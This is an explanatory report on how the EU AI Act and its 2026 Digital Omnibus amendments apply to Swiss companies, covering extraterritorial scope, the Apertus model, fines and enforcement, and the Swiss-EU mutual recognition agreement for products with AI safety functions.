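# Switzerland and the EU AI Act: effects on Swiss companies, mutual recognition and the choice not to copy the Act

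## The AI Act and Switzerland's position outside the EU

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until 2030. Switzerland is not in the EU, so the Act does not bind it. But the EU is Switzerland's largest export market, and a Swiss company that sells an AI system there has to meet the same requirements as an EU company. The Swiss authorities had no vote on those requirements and do not enforce them. They still have to decide how Swiss law should regulate AI alongside the Act.

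On 22 November 2023, the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, ordered a review of possible ways to regulate AI that would be compatible with both the AI Act and a treaty on AI then under negotiation at the Council of Europe. The Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) prepared the resulting *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) with the foreign ministry's Europe Division and submitted it on 12 February 2025. The overview remains the main official account of how the Act affects Switzerland, but its legal analysis covers the law only up to 31 August 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in the Official Journal as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved several of the Act's dates that matter most to exporters.

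### Why EU law does not apply automatically

An EU regulation applies directly to companies and courts in the 27 member states, without a national statute. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are outside the EU but belong with it to the European Economic Area (EEA). A joint committee can add single-market legislation to the EEA agreement, and those three countries then apply it too. EU acts intended for the EEA carry the words "Text with EEA relevance" under their titles, as the Digital Omnibus does. Swiss voters rejected EEA membership in a referendum in December 1992, so EU legislation cannot take effect in Switzerland this way.

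Switzerland has negotiated its access to the single market one sector at a time. Separate agreements cover air transport, land transport, the free movement of persons and, through the mutual recognition agreement (MRA), the testing and certification of certain industrial products. None of them makes the AI Act part of Swiss law. That would require the Swiss parliament to legislate or the two sides to write the Act's rules into an agreement. When OFCOM reported in early 2025, Switzerland had no general AI statute of its own either. It had rules for particular sectors and broader laws, such as the one on data protection, that apply to AI as to any other technology.

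The AI Act can apply to Swiss companies because the EU regulates its own market. According to the Federal Office of Communications, the Act does not in principle apply to Switzerland but does cover Swiss actors operating in the EU internal market. It can also apply to a company outside the EU if the results its system produces are used in the EU.

### A law about products

The Act is an EU product law, like those on toys, lifts and medical devices. These laws set requirements that a product must meet before anyone may sell it, and a product that meets them can be sold in every member state. OFCOM names safety and free movement as the Act's aims. It adds that the Act protects fundamental rights only indirectly, because it imposes duties on companies and public bodies but gives the people affected by an AI system few rights they can invoke themselves.

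Those duties depend on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. If a company in Basel writes software that ranks job applicants and sells it under its own brand to a department store in Milan, the Basel company is the provider and the store is the deployer. Public authorities can hold either role, and a company that gives its system away can still be a provider.

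Most of the Act deals with providers of high-risk systems. The provider must draw up the plan for monitoring a system after its sale, as the Act's definition of post-market monitoring shows in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act. OFCOM's overview wrongly assigns this task to deployers.

A customer that adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk use becomes the provider of the adapted system in place of the original provider. The Omnibus specifies that the original provider must then give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A Swiss software supplier with customers in the EU would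 therefore benefit from stating this in its terms of use.

### Four levels of risk

OFCOM describes the Act as a scale with four levels, which run from an outright ban to almost no regulation.

- **Unacceptable risk.** The EU prohibits these practices, with a few exceptions. One is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour over time and then treating them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did.
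- **High risk.** The provider must meet strict requirements before the system reaches the market, among them risk management, data quality and detailed documentation. Software that filters job applications is an example.
- **Limited risk.** Transparency duties apply. The provider of an image generator, for instance, must mark the output as artificial.
- **Minimal risk.** A spam filter is the usual example. OFCOM lists no obligations at this level apart from voluntary codes of conduct.

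The last entry needs a small correction, because Article 4 of the Act imposes a duty concerning staff's "AI literacy" on providers and deployers of any AI system, even a spam filter. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so companies must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The categories can also overlap, since a high-risk system may carry transparency duties as well.

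### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can count as high-risk because of what people use it for, or because it is part of a product that EU law already regulates.

Annex III of the Act lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Employment uses include targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring performance. Essential services uses include checking individuals' creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance, both of which are relevant to Swiss banks and insurers with customers in the EU. Software that detects financial fraud is exempt.

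A system on the list can still fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment that a person then makes. The provider must document that judgement and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption, which excludes much recruitment and credit software.

Annex I covers regulated products. An AI system falls into this category only if it is a safety component of a product under one of the listed EU laws, or is such a product itself, and that product requires a conformity assessment by an independent body. Software that controls the dose in an infusion pump would plausibly qualify. The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or performance, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

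Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets the legal requirements. Depending on the product, either the manufacturer or an independent organisation carries it out. Organisations that the EU has designated for this purpose are called notified bodies. The provider of a recruitment tool assesses its own system, while the maker of an AI-based medical device follows the procedure in the law on medical devices.

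The difference between the two sections of Annex I now matters more to Switzerland's engineering industry. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, lifts, toys and radio equipment, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, in addition to the product law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, cars and railways, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the EU is to write equivalent requirements into the law for each sector. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so a Swiss maker of machine tools with AI safety functions will find its AI requirements in the EU's Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add these requirements through a supplementary act that applies by 2 August 2028, and they must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's.

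### General-purpose AI models

The four levels classify systems, meaning finished applications. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. OFCOM gives GPT-4 as an example of such a model and ChatGPT as an application built on it. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Stricter duties apply to the most capable models because their faults could spread through the many products that depend on them. The Commission alone supervises compliance with this chapter, while national authorities oversee most AI systems.

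A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model is the provider of the tool and has all the high-risk duties of that role, but building the tool does not make it the provider of the model.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act's general application date has been 2 August 2026 from the start, with some provisions applying earlier and others later. The Omnibus changed these exceptions but not the general date.

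| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose AI models; rules on notified bodies; most provisions on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including transparency duties and fines for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of artificial content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
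| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose AI models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for the regulated products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The rules in the first three rows already apply. Under the amended Act, the new bans and the marking duty for existing generators start on 2 December 2026. *Digital omnibus on AI*, a commentary by the law firm COBALT, warns companies not to read the Omnibus as a general postponement, because the transparency duties began in August 2026 as planned. Swiss providers of chatbots or image generators with users in the EU gained little or no time from the amendment.

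The Omnibus gave providers of high-risk systems sixteen more months to meet the requirements for listed uses, which would have started on 2 August 2026, and twelve more months to meet those for regulated products, which would have started a year later. The main cause of the delay was a lack of technical standards. A system that follows the official European standards is presumed to meet the Act's requirements; without them, its provider must work out for itself what a phrase like "sufficiently representative" data means. The European Commission had wanted the standards by August 2025, but the standardisation bodies CEN and CENELEC could not deliver them in time. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council also cite member states' delays in setting up supervisory authorities, and conclude that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification.

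The new dates also matter for manufacturers with long product cycles, because the high-risk requirements do not apply to a system that was on the EU market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, the relevant event is the first lawful placing on the market of a unit of the same type and model. A Swiss manufacturer that sells the first unit of an AI-based medical device in the EU in July 2028 may therefore keep selling identical units for years without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, though the law on medical devices still applies in full. Software changes more often than hardware, so how useful this exemption is will probably depend on how large an update must be to count as a significant change.

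OFCOM's overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act applies, "with certain exceptions". That was accurate in February 2025, but the high-risk requirements now start sixteen months later for recruitment tools and two years later for medical devices. The overview's account of the roles and risk levels is much less outdated, since the Omnibus kept both.

### The Council of Europe's AI Convention

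The treaty the Federal Council had in mind in 2023 is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, or AI Convention. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and Switzerland is a member. Switzerland chaired the negotiations, in which 57 countries took part, including all G7 members. The Council of Europe adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, and Switzerland signed on 27 March 2025. A country must ratify the treaty before it is obliged to carry it out.

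The Convention and the Act define an AI system in nearly the same words but impose very different obligations. The Act specifies what a company's recruitment software, for example, must be able to do, what documents must accompany it and how the company must prove both. Under the Convention, states must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, follow principles such as transparency and non-discrimination, provide legal remedies, and have a way of assessing risks and harmful effects. They can largely decide how to do this. The Convention bans no application of AI and requires states only to examine whether they need bans or moratoria.

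The Convention applies directly to what public authorities do with AI, but it gives states the most latitude over private companies, where each state declares which measures it intends to take. The Federal Office of Communications found that industry self-regulation without any government measures would probably not be enough. A state can satisfy the Convention with a few amendments to existing laws or with a comprehensive statute, and it need not regulate AI as a product. Ratification would therefore not require Switzerland to adopt the AI Act's rules, though Swiss exporters would not be exempt from them.

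## When the AI Act applies to a Swiss company

A Swiss company can come under the AI Act without an office, a server or an employee in the EU. Under Article 2, the Act applies if the company places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, if it puts a system into service there, or if someone in the EU uses its system's output. Mathys and Brunner (2025) called the exact extent of this reach "still unclear" in a law firm's newsletter, *Relevance of EU regulations in the digital sector for Swiss companies*. Guidance from the European Commission has since answered part of the question.

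### Placing on the market and putting into service

A company places a system or model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer in the EU for first use, or starts using its own system there. A Swiss insurer that builds a claims tool and runs it at its Milan branch has put the tool into service in the EU without selling anything.

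cdbf.ch's *Yet another European regulation with extraterritorial application?*, a commentary on a Swiss banking-law site, points out that companies can put only systems into service, because the Act treats a model as a component. The commentary also takes the word "first" seriously: a company that passes on a system already on the EU market does not place it there again. Such a reseller may still have duties, since Article 2 also covers importers and distributors.

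*The EU AI Act* (Staub, Eichenberger and Rizza, 2025) assesses online offers by signs that the seller is aiming at EU customers, such as prices in euros, local delivery or targeted advertising. By that test, a Swiss web shop is probably not on the EU market if its only link to the EU is that people there can open its website.

### When someone in the EU uses the output

The condition about output reaches further. It covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the predictions, content, recommendations or decisions of their system are "used in the Union", even if the system runs only on a server in Switzerland. Recital 22 gives the reason. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles but cannot use them to override the text.) Without this condition, a company in Frankfurt could send job applications to a contractor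 in Zurich, have a high-risk system there rank them, and use the ranking in Frankfurt. The Act's requirements would not apply to the system because it would never have been on the EU market.

The *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's legal study for the OFCOM overview, identifies a flaw in the Act's drafting. On one reading of the Act's definitions, a company is a "provider" only if it places a system on the EU market or puts it into service. A Swiss developer that does neither would not be a provider, so the output condition could never apply to it as one. On the other reading, the condition implicitly widens the definition. The study considers it more likely that the EU legislature wanted the wider reading. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations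 for certain AI systems* (2026) also adopt it, treating developers outside the EU as providers if people in the EU use their systems' output.

A second difficulty is that Article 2 covers output that *is used* in the EU, while recital 22 refers to output *intended to be used* there. Read literally, Article 2 could bring a Swiss company under the Act because of a single unexpected reader in the EU. cdbf.ch would exclude such accidental use. It gives the example of an American company that publishes AI analyses of the US stock market, to which an investor in the EU subscribes in order to trade European shares. Some lawyers also read "intended" as implying a minimum threshold, though the Act contains no such threshold.

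The Commission's 2026 guidelines take a position between the two wordings. If a provider's system is not on the EU market, "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use in the EU should not by itself bring the provider under the Act. A deployer outside the EU has to comply if it foresees that its content will circulate there, and posting a deepfake on the open internet counts as foreseeing it. It does not have to comply if the content reaches the EU through channels it could neither foresee nor control. This test is wider than one based on intention, because a company can foresee that its content will reach people in the EU without intending it to.

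These guidelines cover only the transparency duties in Article 50, and they do not bind the Court of Justice of the EU, which has the final say on what the Act means. They also leave national authorities free to treat the output itself as non-compliant. However, the foreseeability test may well extend beyond Article 50, because it would be odd for the same words in Article 2 to mean one thing for chatbots and another for recruitment software.

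### Four cases

A Zurich firm that sells CV-screening software to a German employer is covered because it places a system on the EU market, regardless of where the software runs. Recruitment is a listed high-risk use, so the firm has the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 would treat a tool that filters and ranks candidates as high-risk where its scores are the main input to the decision, even if the firm argues that the tool only assists human recruiters. The draft would also treat a system marketed for broad use as high-risk unless the provider excludes the high-risk uses, so a vague product description would not exempt the firm.

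cdbf.ch concludes that the Act should not apply to a Swiss company that uses AI to filter applications for a post in Switzerland, even if some come from the EU, because the company uses the results only at its Swiss head office. The Act would apply if the company sent a ranking to its Munich subsidiary to fill a post there.

The Act clearly applies to a Swiss contractor that runs a high-risk system for an EU client and sends back the results, since recital 22 gives this example. The contractor is a deployer, and also the provider if it built the system. The client's duties are less clear. In its 2026 guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that a company is not a deployer if it only commissions an advertising agency and has no say in how the agency uses AI. If the same reasoning applies to high-risk systems, the Swiss contractor could be the only party with a deployer's duties.

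It is unclear whether the Act applies to a Geneva bank that scores the creditworthiness of a customer living in France. Credit scoring of individuals is a high-risk use, so it matters a good deal where the bank "uses" the score. If a loan officer reads it and decides in Geneva, the reasoning on recruitment suggests that the output stays in Switzerland. But according to cdbf.ch, the Act could apply when a Swiss financial intermediary uses AI to serve clients resident in the EU, and recital 22 lists protecting people in the EU among the Act's aims. The Commission's guidelines help little here because they cover content that reaches an audience, and a credit score may never leave the bank.

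Whether the Act applies would probably depend on the details. The bank has a weak case for falling outside the Act if it advertises loans in France, or if its app sends an automated refusal straight to the customer's phone in Annemasse. Its case is better if the customer works in Geneva and applied at a branch. If the Act does apply, Article 86 may entitle the customer to an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

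The last case is a chatbot that someone in the EU reaches by chance, such as when a person in Austria asks a question of a chatbot that a heating company in Chur built for local customers. Read literally, Article 2 covers this. Before there was any published practice, cdbf.ch reached the same conclusion about a Swiss bank whose chatbot EU residents can use. Under the Commission's guidelines, one chance visitor should not be enough for the Act to apply. The conclusion about the bank probably still holds, because a bank with customers in the EU can foresee their questions. Little is at stake in any case. The provider must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and adding a notice to the chat window costs less than getting a legal opinion on whether it is necessary.

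### Apertus, a Swiss general-purpose model

The conditions on output and on putting into service apply only to AI systems. A general-purpose model comes under the Act when someone places it on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this includes offering the model through a programming interface or uploading it to a public repository from which people in the EU can download it. If a Swiss developer supplies a model to a Swiss customer, and the customer builds it into a product sold in the EU, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market and the developer to be its provider. The developer can avoid this only by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU, in which case the customer becomes the provider.

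The best-known Swiss example is Apertus, an open language model that ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025 and updated to version 1.5 in July 2026. Its makers do not dispute that the Act applies. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which uses the EU's template, lists the institute as the provider and 14 July 2026 as the date it placed version 1.5 on the EU market.

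The main compliance claim in *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) is that its data filters were designed to meet the "data provisions of the EU AI Act". The developers removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including older copies of those sites. They also filtered out personal information and used a training method that makes the model less able to repeat long passages word for word. The claim doesn't cover the whole Act, but it addresses the copyright duty, from which open models are not exempt.

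Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties and do not have to appoint a representative in the EU, but they must still publish the summary of training content. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the provider must not monetise the model.

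The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model's download page, gives 17 trillion training tokens (word fragments) for the larger, 70-billion-parameter version. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of about 7 × 10²⁴. That is about 70% of the threshold, and the publicly funded project plans more capable versions.

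It is unclear whether the licence qualifies for the exemption. Apertus uses the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but anyone downloading version 1.5 must also share contact details and accept an acceptable use policy. The Commission allows reasonable user checks, so the contact details requirement is unlikely to matter. The use policy could matter, because the Commission's guidelines start from the position that a licence should impose no restrictions on use beyond attribution and passing on the same terms. If the policy is more restrictive than the Commission tolerates, the institute loses the exemption and needs an EU representative. The public summary names no representative, which is consistent with the institute relying on the exemption.

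AIAL, a research group that grades these summaries, gave the summary for the first version of Apertus an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, the best results of any it had assessed (*Apertus*, 2026). The institute has not signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for such models, so it has to show compliance by other means.

A company that fine-tunes Apertus becomes the provider of a modified model only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute, which few will. But a chatbot built on Apertus and offered in the EU is an AI system, and the transparency duties apply to AI systems even when they are open source. Users of Apertus can have duties too. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* reports that Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses the model to prepare local political news for its daily newsletter. If Bajour has subscribers across the border in Germany or France, Article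 50 could require it to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless an editor reviews the text and the outlet takes editorial responsibility.

### Duties and the authorised representative

Once the Act applies, a company's main duties are these.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | Risk management, data quality, documentation, conformity assessment, registration, name and contact address on the system | Use according to instructions, human oversight, monitoring, informing people about whom the system helps to decide |
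| System with transparency duties | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; machine-readable marking of generated content | Labelling deepfakes and some public-interest texts; informing people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation |
| Any other system | Support for staff's AI literacy | Support for staff's AI literacy |
| General-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | None for the model as such |

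AI agents carry out tasks such as bookings on a person's behalf. Their providers must design them to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for.

Like any provider outside the EU, a Swiss provider of a high-risk system must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before the system goes on the market there (Article 22). Article 54 contains the same rule for general-purpose models. The representative makes sure that a high-risk system is in the EU's database, gives the authorities the documents they ask for, and cooperates with them. It must also end the mandate if it has reason to believe the provider is breaking the Act.

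Deployers do not need a representative, nor do providers of ordinary chatbots. The wording of Article 22 also seems to exclude providers that the Act covers only because someone in the EU uses their system's output, since they never put a system on the EU market. The contractor described in recital 22 could therefore have all the other duties of a high-risk provider but no one in the EU for an authority to contact.

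The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Staub and colleagues expected the Act to cover considerably more companies outside the EU once those rules apply, but gave no figure.

### Fines and enforcement across the border

Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For breaches of most other duties, including those on transparency and general-purpose models, the limit is €15 million or 3%. For giving false or misleading information to the authorities, it is €7.5 million or 1%. The higher figure applies to large companies, but for small and medium-sized ones, fines under Article 99, which covers AI systems, are capped at the lower figure. A Zurich software firm with 40 employees and a turnover of €10 million would face at most €300,000 for failing to assess its recruitment tool, not €15 million.

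If a system breaks the rules, a member state's market surveillance authority can demand corrections and, if the provider does nothing, restrict the system or take it off the market. It can also order measures against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority has these powers even if the provider has no office in the EU. It can approach the provider's representative, importer or distributor, and customers in the EU have their own duties as deployers.

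EU authorities have no such powers inside Switzerland, so they cannot search a Zurich office or question its staff. Swiss law may even restrict voluntary help. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it an offence to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission. According to the Bundesamt für Justiz, a representative asked for information held in Switzerland might break this law by passing it to an EU authority without permission, if obtaining it was a matter for the Swiss authorities. A provider can reduce the risk by giving its representative the technical file before any authority asks for it, which the Act largely requires anyway.

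Collecting a fine would also be difficult. States generally do not enforce each other's administrative fines without a treaty, and the AI Act makes no such arrangement with Switzerland. An authority would probably have to look for assets inside the EU, such as a bank account or money that EU customers owe the company. A Swiss firm with no assets there might avoid paying, but the authority could still keep its product off the EU market.

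## Mutual recognition and Swiss products that contain AI

The mutual recognition agreement (MRA) between Switzerland and the EU covers industrial products, so it does not help the Zurich firm that sells CV-screening software in Germany. Swiss makers of lifts, toys or cableways depend heavily on the agreement, which gives them nearly the same access to the EU market as their EU competitors. They will lose part of that access for products with AI safety functions when the AI Act's duties for regulated products start on 2 August 2028, unless Switzerland and the EU extend the agreement first.

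### One assessment for two markets

A manufacturer that wants to sell a product abroad has to prove that it meets the rules there. If each country requires proof from its own testers, the manufacturer pays several times for much the same work. The MRA, in force since 1 June 2002, spares companies this expense in trade between Switzerland and the EU. In most of the sectors it covers, the two sides treat their technical rules as equivalent. According to *MRA Switzerland*, a web page of the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), a Swiss conformity assessment body can therefore test a product against Swiss rules, and its assessment is valid for the EU market. An EU body's assessment is likewise valid for the Swiss market. Both kinds of assessment are valid regardless of where the product comes from.

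The manufacturer then affixes the CE marking to certify that the product meets the EU's requirements. Switzerland does not require this marking but accepts it in place of its own.

The MRA also saves paperwork. The Federal Council's factsheet *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (13 March 2026) gives the example of a medium-sized Swiss maker of machine tools for the optical industry, which earns only about a fifth of its revenue in Switzerland. Unlike its American competitor, the company does not need an importer or authorised representative in the EU and does not have to print their contact details on its machines.

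Whenever the EU substantially revises its rules for a sector, Switzerland has to adapt its own to keep them equivalent, and the two sides then have to update the relevant chapter of the agreement. A Joint Committee with one representative from each side can do this by joint decision. The most recent decision that SECO lists took effect on 22 December 2017.

Official figures for the agreement's coverage differ. The Federal Council states that the agreement's 20 product sectors account for 76% of Switzerland's industrial exports to the EU. A year earlier, OFCOM put the share at about two thirds, based on 2023 trade statistics. Both figures can be correct, because OFCOM's includes imports as well as exports. The Federal Council's figure is therefore the relevant one for exporters. If both figures refer to the same year, the agreement covers less than two thirds of Swiss imports.

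### The twelve sectors

OFCOM found that the AI Act affects 12 of the 20 sectors. The table compares them with the two sections of the Act's Annex I as it stands after the Digital Omnibus. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, but apply to products under Section B only through the law for each sector.

| MRA chapter | Product sector | Section of Annex I |
|---|---|---|
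| 1 | Machinery | B (A until July 2026) |
| 2 | Personal protective equipment | A |
| 3 | Toys | A |
| 4 | Medical devices | A |
| 5 | Gas appliances and boilers | A |
| 6 | Pressure equipment | A |
| 7 | Radio and telecommunications terminal equipment | A |
| 8 | Equipment for explosive atmospheres | A |
| 12 | Motor vehicles | B |
| 13 | Agricultural and forestry tractors | B |
| 17 | Lifts | A |
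| 19 | Cableways | A |

The count of 12 is right, but OFCOM was wrong to expect products in all 12 sectors to need an additional assessment under the AI Act by a body in the EU. That was never true of vehicles and tractors, which the Federal Office of Justice had correctly placed in Section B in its study for the same overview. Since July 2026 it is no longer true of machinery either. Nine sectors remain in Section A. The EU stopped recognising Swiss assessments for one of them, medical devices, in 2021, so the Act threatens working recognition in the other eight.

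Even in those eight, many products will not count as high-risk, for instance because the AI in them has no safety function or because the manufacturer may assess them itself. Nobody knows how many Swiss exports will, and OFCOM found no reliable figures even for the size of the Swiss AI market. The list could also shrink in practice. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the European Commission can now limit the Act's application in Section A sectors whose own law already has specific rules for certain AI systems.

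Machinery moved because its makers would have had to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a commentary by the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP, says that in principle a machine builder now needs no separate assessment under the AI Act.

That helps a German machine builder more than a Swiss one, because the Swiss builder can rely on a Swiss assessment only as long as the MRA's chapter on machinery is kept in line with the EU's Machinery Regulation. The EU adopted that regulation in 2023 to replace an older directive, and it applies from January 2027. OFCOM listed machinery, toys and construction products among the sectors where the EU might refuse the next update. If the EU refused it for machinery, a Swiss machine would need an assessment in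 the EU whether or not it contained AI.

### A cableway in three stages

Suppose a Swiss chairlift manufacturer sells to ski resorts in Austria. Its newest component is an AI camera system that checks whether passengers have closed the safety bar and stops the lift if they have not. EU cableway law requires an independent body to assess such a safety component, so the system will be high-risk under the AI Act. A camera that only counts skiers to shorten the queue would not be high-risk.

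Today, the company needs one assessment. A Swiss body tests the camera system against Swiss cableway rules, the company puts the CE marking on it, and the Austrian resort can buy it. The company has no representative in the EU, and the packaging carries no importer's address.

**From 2 August 2028, without a change to the MRA**, the Swiss body can still certify that the system meets the cableway rules, but not that it meets the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight, because the agreement does not cover them. A body in the EU has to certify those under EU law. The company must also appoint an authorised representative for the AI aspects, here the camera's software, although it would have none for the chairlift. The importer must add its contact details to the packaging.

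OFCOM calls the result a double conformity assessment and expects companies to spend extra time and money on it, though it does not estimate how much. For products in Section A, the Act adds its requirements to the assessment that the sector's law already requires, so an Austrian competitor can have one body check everything in one procedure. The Swiss company may be able to avoid the duplication by hiring the same body, whose cableway certificate would also be valid in Switzerland under the MRA. The company would still need the representative and the importer's address, but much of the loss would fall on the Swiss assessment body, whose customers would have good reason to get all their assessments done in the EU.

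Under an extended MRA, Swiss law would contain AI requirements for cableways equivalent to the Act's, and the agreement would list both sets of requirements. A designated Swiss body could check the brakes and the camera software together. The company would again need only one assessment, and no representative or importer's address.

### What happened to medical devices

The second stage resembles what Swiss makers of medical devices have experienced since 2021. The EU adopted a new medical device regulation in 2017 and applied it from 26 May 2021. Switzerland passed matching legislation, but the EU declined to update the MRA's chapter on medical devices, and Swiss manufacturers lost recognition of their assessments the day the regulation began to apply.

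The reason was a lack of progress in negotiations over a general framework, which the EU wanted for updating its agreements with Switzerland and settling disputes about them. Medical devices had little to do with it. The Federal Council broke off the negotiations that same day.

Swiss manufacturers have since had to get their devices assessed in the EU and appoint a representative there. The category includes about half a million types of device, from tweezers to pacemakers. The costs of assessment and representation depend only partly on how much a company sells, so they weigh most on small, specialised firms. Similarly, the Federal Council expects that losing recognition for machinery would in some cases severely affect Swiss companies that compete with larger ones in the EU.

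Patients in Switzerland are also worse off, because Swiss authorities no longer take part in the EU's market surveillance for medical devices. This makes it harder for the authorities to get the information they need to act quickly against an unsafe product.

The Federal Council's factsheet confusingly uses a hip prosthesis as an example of a product that a Swiss company can sell in the EU without additional time or cost. The same factsheet lists medical devices, which include hip prostheses, as the sector that the missing updates currently affect. The example describes how the agreement worked before May 2021.

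For AI, the precedent means that matching the EU's rules is not enough. According to the Bundesamt für Justiz, even if Switzerland passed an AI law modelled on the EU's, the EU would not recognise Swiss assessments of the AI aspects until the two sides had updated the MRA. Makers of AI products have neither an updated agreement nor the equivalent Swiss law that medical device makers had when they asked for recognition.

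### What an extension to AI would require

Removing the new barriers completely would take two steps, according to the Bundesamt für Justiz. Switzerland would have to align its product rules with the relevant ones in the AI Act, and Switzerland and the EU would then have to include those rules in the MRA. Extending the MRA in this way should not require Swiss versions of the Act's bans, its list of high-risk uses or its chapter on general-purpose models, because social scoring and credit checks have nothing to do with products such as lifts and chairlifts.

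For the second step, OFCOM considers an extension possible only once the bilateral package is in force. Switzerland and the EU signed this set of agreements on 2 March 2026, and it addresses the dispute that led to the medical device makers losing their access. Under the package, both sides would have to keep the MRA up to date with new EU legislation in the areas it covers. Switzerland would need provisions that achieve the same result as the EU's, but would not have to copy the text. If the EU again refused an update, Switzerland could take the matter to arbitration, which it cannot do now. Swiss authorities would also take part in EU market surveillance, and Switzerland could contribute to the preparation of new EU rules but not vote on them.

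The package does not appear to bring the AI Act into the MRA. The Federal Council does not mention the Act in its factsheet and says that the changes to the MRA currently require no amendment of Swiss law. That could hardly be true if the changes included the Act, because Switzerland has no AI product rules that could count as equivalent.

It is harder to say whether the duty to keep the agreement up to date would bring the Act in later. That duty applies to EU legislation in the areas the MRA covers. These include lifts, toys and cableways, for which the Act sets requirements, but most of the Act concerns other things. Switzerland could argue that a general law on AI lies outside an agreement about particular products. The EU could reply that the Act's product requirements are among the rules a lift must meet, and that Swiss and EU rules for lifts are no longer equivalent without them. The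 arbitration procedure might have to settle the dispute.

Switzerland would have a weaker case for staying out of the AI requirements for machinery, vehicles and tractors, because the MRA already follows the sector laws that will contain them. If the package enters into force, Switzerland would probably have to match the AI requirements for machines as part of an ordinary update, without deciding whether to adopt the AI Act.

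#### Article 39 and a possible halfway solution

Under Article 39 of the AI Act, a body in a non-EU country can do the work of a notified body if the EU has concluded an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The existing MRA has the form of such an agreement but does not cover the Act. Recital 127 states that the agreement must extend to these assessments, and it encourages the Commission to negotiate mutual recognition agreements for this purpose.

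Article 39 concerns the competence of the assessment body, and its text does not require the country to have an AI law like the EU's. The MRA already works this way for hot water boilers and prepackages (goods packed in fixed quantities, such as bottled drinks), for which Swiss and EU rules are not equivalent. Swiss manufacturers have to follow EU rules for the units they export, but according to SECO a Swiss body can still assess those units.

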